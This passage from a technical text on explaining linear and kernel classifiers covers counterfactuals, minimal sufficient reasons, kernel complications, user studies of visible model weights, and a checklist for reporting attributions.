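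*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for using models simple enough to need no separate explanation. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates a black box. This second model can't match the black box everywhere, because then it could replace it, and one that agrees 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent. It may also use different features from the black box. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending, and accused COMPAS of depending on race because the linear model did. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

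This objection applies to LIME, but not to the exact contributions of a linear score, which repeat the model's calculation. It applies partly to exact Shapley values for a Gaussian classifier, which add up correctly for one input but can't be used to work out the score of another.

Rudin also argues that simple models can be as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms performed within 1 percent of each other, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements. She reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict reoffending as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If 1 percent of those entries contained typing errors, more than half of all COMPAS surveys would have at least one error.

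When a linear model has thousands of features, the natural remedy is to look for a model with fewer. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that many models often predict about equally well, so people can choose a simple one. Finding the best linear regression with a fixed number of nonzero weights is a hard combinatorial problem, but they describe a recent algorithm that handles up to 100,000 candidate features. A short model will be less accurate, though, if the outcome depends a little on each of thousands of features.

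Short models also have problems. Haufe and colleagues note that a sparse linear model can still give weight to a suppressor. In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) argue that interpretable models must also be explained when people want only the minimum information that settles a decision. For example, a path through a decision tree can contain any number of redundant conditions, according to *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024). Similarly, x₁ = 1 settles the decision in the three-feature classifier, so the other two terms are unnecessary.

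### The nearest counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would change the decision. For a linear classifier, the smallest such change leads just past the nearest boundary point, which served earlier as a baseline:

x − f(x)w/‖w‖².

The score changes fastest along w, by ‖w‖ per unit of distance, so the shortest distance from x to the boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖. In the running example, the closest boundary point to (3, 2) is (1, 2).

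The formula does not account for which changes are possible. The refused loan applicant had an income of $30,000, two late payments, no bankruptcy and a score of −0.3. The nearest boundary point has an income of about $30,290, 1.94 late payments and −0.11 bankruptcies. Because distance depends on units, measuring income in thousands of dollars would cut the suggested increase in income from about $290 to $3.

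Changing only the features that the applicant can change is more useful. If only feature j changes, the score reaches zero when xⱼ changes by −f(x)/wⱼ. For income, this is a rise of $6,000 regardless of the units used to measure it, so an income just above $36,000 would be enough.

For yes-or-no features, we can reverse a positive decision with the fewest changes by switching features in order of how much each switch lowers the score, largest drop first, until the class changes. In the three-feature example, no single switch changes the class, but switching x₁ and either of the other features does.

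A counterfactual for the model may not be good advice. Lipton notes that people can raise their credit score by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which improves their debt ratio but not their ability to repay. The score may also not change as the formula predicts if changing one feature in the world changes another, as in the causal version of the suppressor example.

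### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose current values guarantee the class, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if no feature can be dropped without losing the guarantee. In the three-feature example, {x₁} is a minimal sufficient reason because the score is at least 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 when x₁ is 1. {x₂, x₃} is another, since it also guarantees a score of at least 0.5. A reader who ignored x₃ because it has the smallest contribution would miss this second reason.

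Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, show that sorting is enough to find a smallest sufficient reason. For a positive decision, the steps are:

1. For each feature j, let δⱼ be the amount by which the score would fall if the feature took its worst possible value.
2. Add up all the δⱼ, subtract the score and call the result Φ. With every feature at its worst, the score would be −Φ.
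3. Sort the features by δⱼ, largest first.
4. Fix features at their current values in that order until their δⱼ add up to more than Φ.

Here the δⱼ are 3, 2 and 1, and Φ is 6 − 3.5 = 2.5. Fixing x₁ gives 3, which is already more than 2.5.

The algorithm works because fixing feature j raises the worst-case score by δⱼ, regardless of which other features are fixed. A set of fixed features therefore guarantees the class exactly when its δⱼ add up to more than Φ. Among sets of the same size, the one with the largest δⱼ has the largest total, so no set smaller than the one the algorithm returns can guarantee the class. The δⱼ are ordinary contributions, wⱼ(xⱼ − rⱼ), with the worst possible input as the baseline r.

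To list every minimal reason, the method goes through the sorted features and tries both including and excluding each one. It records a set as soon as the total exceeds Φ, and abandons a branch if the remaining features can't bring the total above Φ. Every recorded set is minimal because its last feature, which has the smallest δⱼ in the set, was needed to exceed Φ, and removing any other feature would lower the total at least as much.

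For numerical features, the worst value depends on the range the analyst allows. The first loan applicant earned $80,000 and had two late payments and no bankruptcy. If an applicant can have up to ten late payments and income can't be negative, the only minimal reason is "income of at least $80,000 and at most two late payments". If the maximum is four, an income of at least $80,000 with no bankruptcy is also sufficient.

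A single decision can have very many reasons. Marques-Silva and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on 37 data sets and listed the reasons for 94,174 decisions, stopping at a million for any one decision. This never took more than 12 seconds per decision. But they found an average of about 29,200 reasons per decision, which is too many for a person to read.

Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, describe one way to summarise them, called formal feature attribution, which gives each feature the proportion of minimal reasons that include it. For the three-feature example, the possible attributions are:

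| Feature | Contribution to the score | Shapley value of the decision | Proportion of minimal reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | ⅔ | ½ |
| x₂ | 2 | ⅙ | ½ |
| x₃ | 1 | ⅙ | ½ |

The proportion gives x₁, which is sufficient alone, no more credit than x₂ or x₃, which are sufficient only together, although Cuartas Granada and colleagues call it an unbiased measure of influence. Listing the reasons is clearer when there are so few.

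Minimal reasons also determine the minimal sets of features that can reverse the decision. Each such set must include at least one feature from every sufficient reason, since any reason left unchanged would still guarantee the class. Here the sets are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}, which match the counterfactuals above.

Some linear decisions have no short reason. *Interpretable DNFs* (2025) calls a model interpretable only if every decision has both a short sufficient reason and a short set of changes that would reverse it, and points out that linear classifiers can fail this test. Suppose a classifier gives a positive decision when more than 500 of its 1,000 binary features are 1. If all of them are 1, every minimal sufficient reason contains 501 features.

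*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) points out that reasons may be too long for people to understand. They can be much shorter if they only have to make the decision highly probable instead of guaranteeing it. Fixing 52 of the 1,000 features is enough for a positive decision with 95 percent probability if the other features behave like independent coin flips. But the analyst must then choose a distribution for the remaining features, which is the same choice that distinguishes marginal from conditional Shapley values.

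### Why kernels make both harder

The boundary of a nonlinear kernel classifier is usually curved, so there is no general formula for the boundary point nearest to x. A search for that point can also fail. In the Gaussian fit, following the gradient downhill from x never reached the negative class.

Sufficient reasons are harder to find because a feature's worst value can depend on the other features. In the polynomial fit, x₂ appears only in the term x₁x₂/4. Its worst value is the lowest possible one if x₁ is positive and the highest if x₁ is negative, so the algorithm has no single δ₂ to sort. The algorithm still works for kernels that are sums over features, such as histogram intersection, because each feature's contribution then has a minimum that doesn't depend on the other features.

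For other kernels, checking a reason means finding the lowest score over all values of the free features. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019) calculates safe bounds by approximating the parts of polynomial and Gaussian kernels. These bounds can be too cautious. In the Gaussian fit, x₁ = 3 guarantees a positive score, because x₂ multiplies the terms for a and b by the same factor. But if x₂ ranges from −3 to 5 and we bound each term separately, the term for a can be as low as 0.0002 and the term for b as low as −0.013. The combined bound is then negative, so the check fails.

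The k-nearest neighbours method classifies an input by a vote among the k most similar training examples. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) proves that finding minimal sufficient reasons can be computationally hard when k is at least 3, and that some versions of the counterfactual problem are hard too. Kernel classifiers also combine similarities to many examples, but this doesn't prove the same for them.

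### What people do with a visible model

All these methods assume that people can use the information they get. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this for linear models in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York City apartments with the help of a linear regression. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its weights or didn't. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for almost all the apartments, so the conditions differed mainly in how the model was presented.

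The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. People who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model, even though following them would have helped. On ordinary apartments, people with a model did better than people without one, but worse than the model alone.

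The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 participants and prices divided by ten, gave the same result. In both experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

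The researchers conclude from the other two experiments that the extra numbers probably distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third, 1,000 participants estimated every price themselves before they saw a model, and showing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting mistakes. In the fourth, half of the 800 participants saw a message that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Showing the weights again made people follow the mistaken predictions more closely if they had not seen the message, but made no significant difference if they had.

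The participants were not property experts, and all did one kind of task. They also saw weights rather than contributions. An attribution relative to a one-bathroom apartment would have shown that two extra bathrooms added $700,000, which seems harder to overlook, but the experiments didn't test this. Visible weights did help the researchers, who used them to predict which apartments the model would overprice.

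Haufe and colleagues' 2026 review of explanations in general describes a growing number of studies that found no link between the presence of explanations and how well people and AI systems perform together. One study they cite found that people accept a system's recommendation whether or not it is correct. An explanation for human decision-makers therefore needs to be tested with them, including on cases that the model gets wrong.

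### Matching the question to a method

Haufe and colleagues recommend starting from what the user needs to know. A regulator may ask whether a protected attribute unduly affects hiring, while a developer may want to find unused features to delete. No single explanation answers both. For linear and kernel classifiers, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Write down the decision, who is asking and what they will do with the answer.
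2. Decide whether the question is about the model, the data or the effects of a change in the world.
3. Choose a method from the table below.
4. Test claims about the score by running the model on changed inputs. Claims about the world need an experiment or causal knowledge.

| Purpose | Method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of a protected attribute | Change only that attribute and recompute the scores, then compare average scores between groups | A nonzero weight may only remove noise |
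| Reasons for one refusal | Contributions relative to accepted applicants; sufficient reasons if the applicant wants to know what settled the decision | The comparison group can change the main reason |
| Debugging | Weights or feature curves, contributions for mistaken cases, and shares of training examples | A large share doesn't predict the effect of removal |
| Scientific discovery | Association-based measures such as activation patterns, compared across several accurate models | Association doesn't establish a cause, and single-feature measures miss interactions |
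| Recourse | Counterfactuals limited to features the person can change | The decision may change without any change in the real outcome |

US lenders generally give at most four reasons for a decision, according to *Towards algorithm auditing*. When a model has many features, the four largest contributions may cover only a small part of the gap between a refused applicant and the comparison group, so it is worth stating how much they cover.

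If two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest checking first whether they explain the same output and features, then whether they use the same baselines and value functions, and then how large the approximation errors are. A disagreement is a real conflict only if it remains after these checks. The second check would have revealed that the methods in the drug-discovery comparison used different value functions.

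### What to report

Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, which they describe as a proposal and not an agreed standard. Adapted to linear and kernel classifiers, it asks for:

- **Model and output:** the kernel, penalty and training data, and whether the numbers divide the score, the log-odds or the probability.
- **Features:** units, coding and grouping of categories, and whether the display hides signs or small contributions.
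- **Baseline:** its exact values or the sample they come from, with the bias on a separate line if it isn't part of the baseline score.
- **Value function:** how the method fills in absent features, or whether it replaces their kernel factors by 1.
- **Path or coalitions:** the path for integrated gradients, or how the method lists or samples coalitions.
- **Guarantees:** which axioms hold, and what total the contributions add up to.
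- **Approximation:** the number of samples, the random seeds and the estimated error, or a statement that the calculation is exact.
- **Sanity checks:** whether the attribution changes when someone randomises the model's weights or the training labels.
- **Faithfulness and stability:** at least one measure of each. A deletion test adds little for a linear score, so it is more informative to refit the model on resampled data and see how much the contributions change.
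- **Known weaknesses:** those that apply to this case. Sarpong and Commey's credit-risk example gives the correlation between income and debt-to-income ratio, 0.71, as a reason for caution.

Other kinds of explanation require reporting a few more details. The shares attributed to training examples depend on the origin and on whether the dual coefficients are unique. Counterfactuals depend on the distance measure and on which features are held fixed. Sufficient reasons depend on the range of values allowed for each feature.
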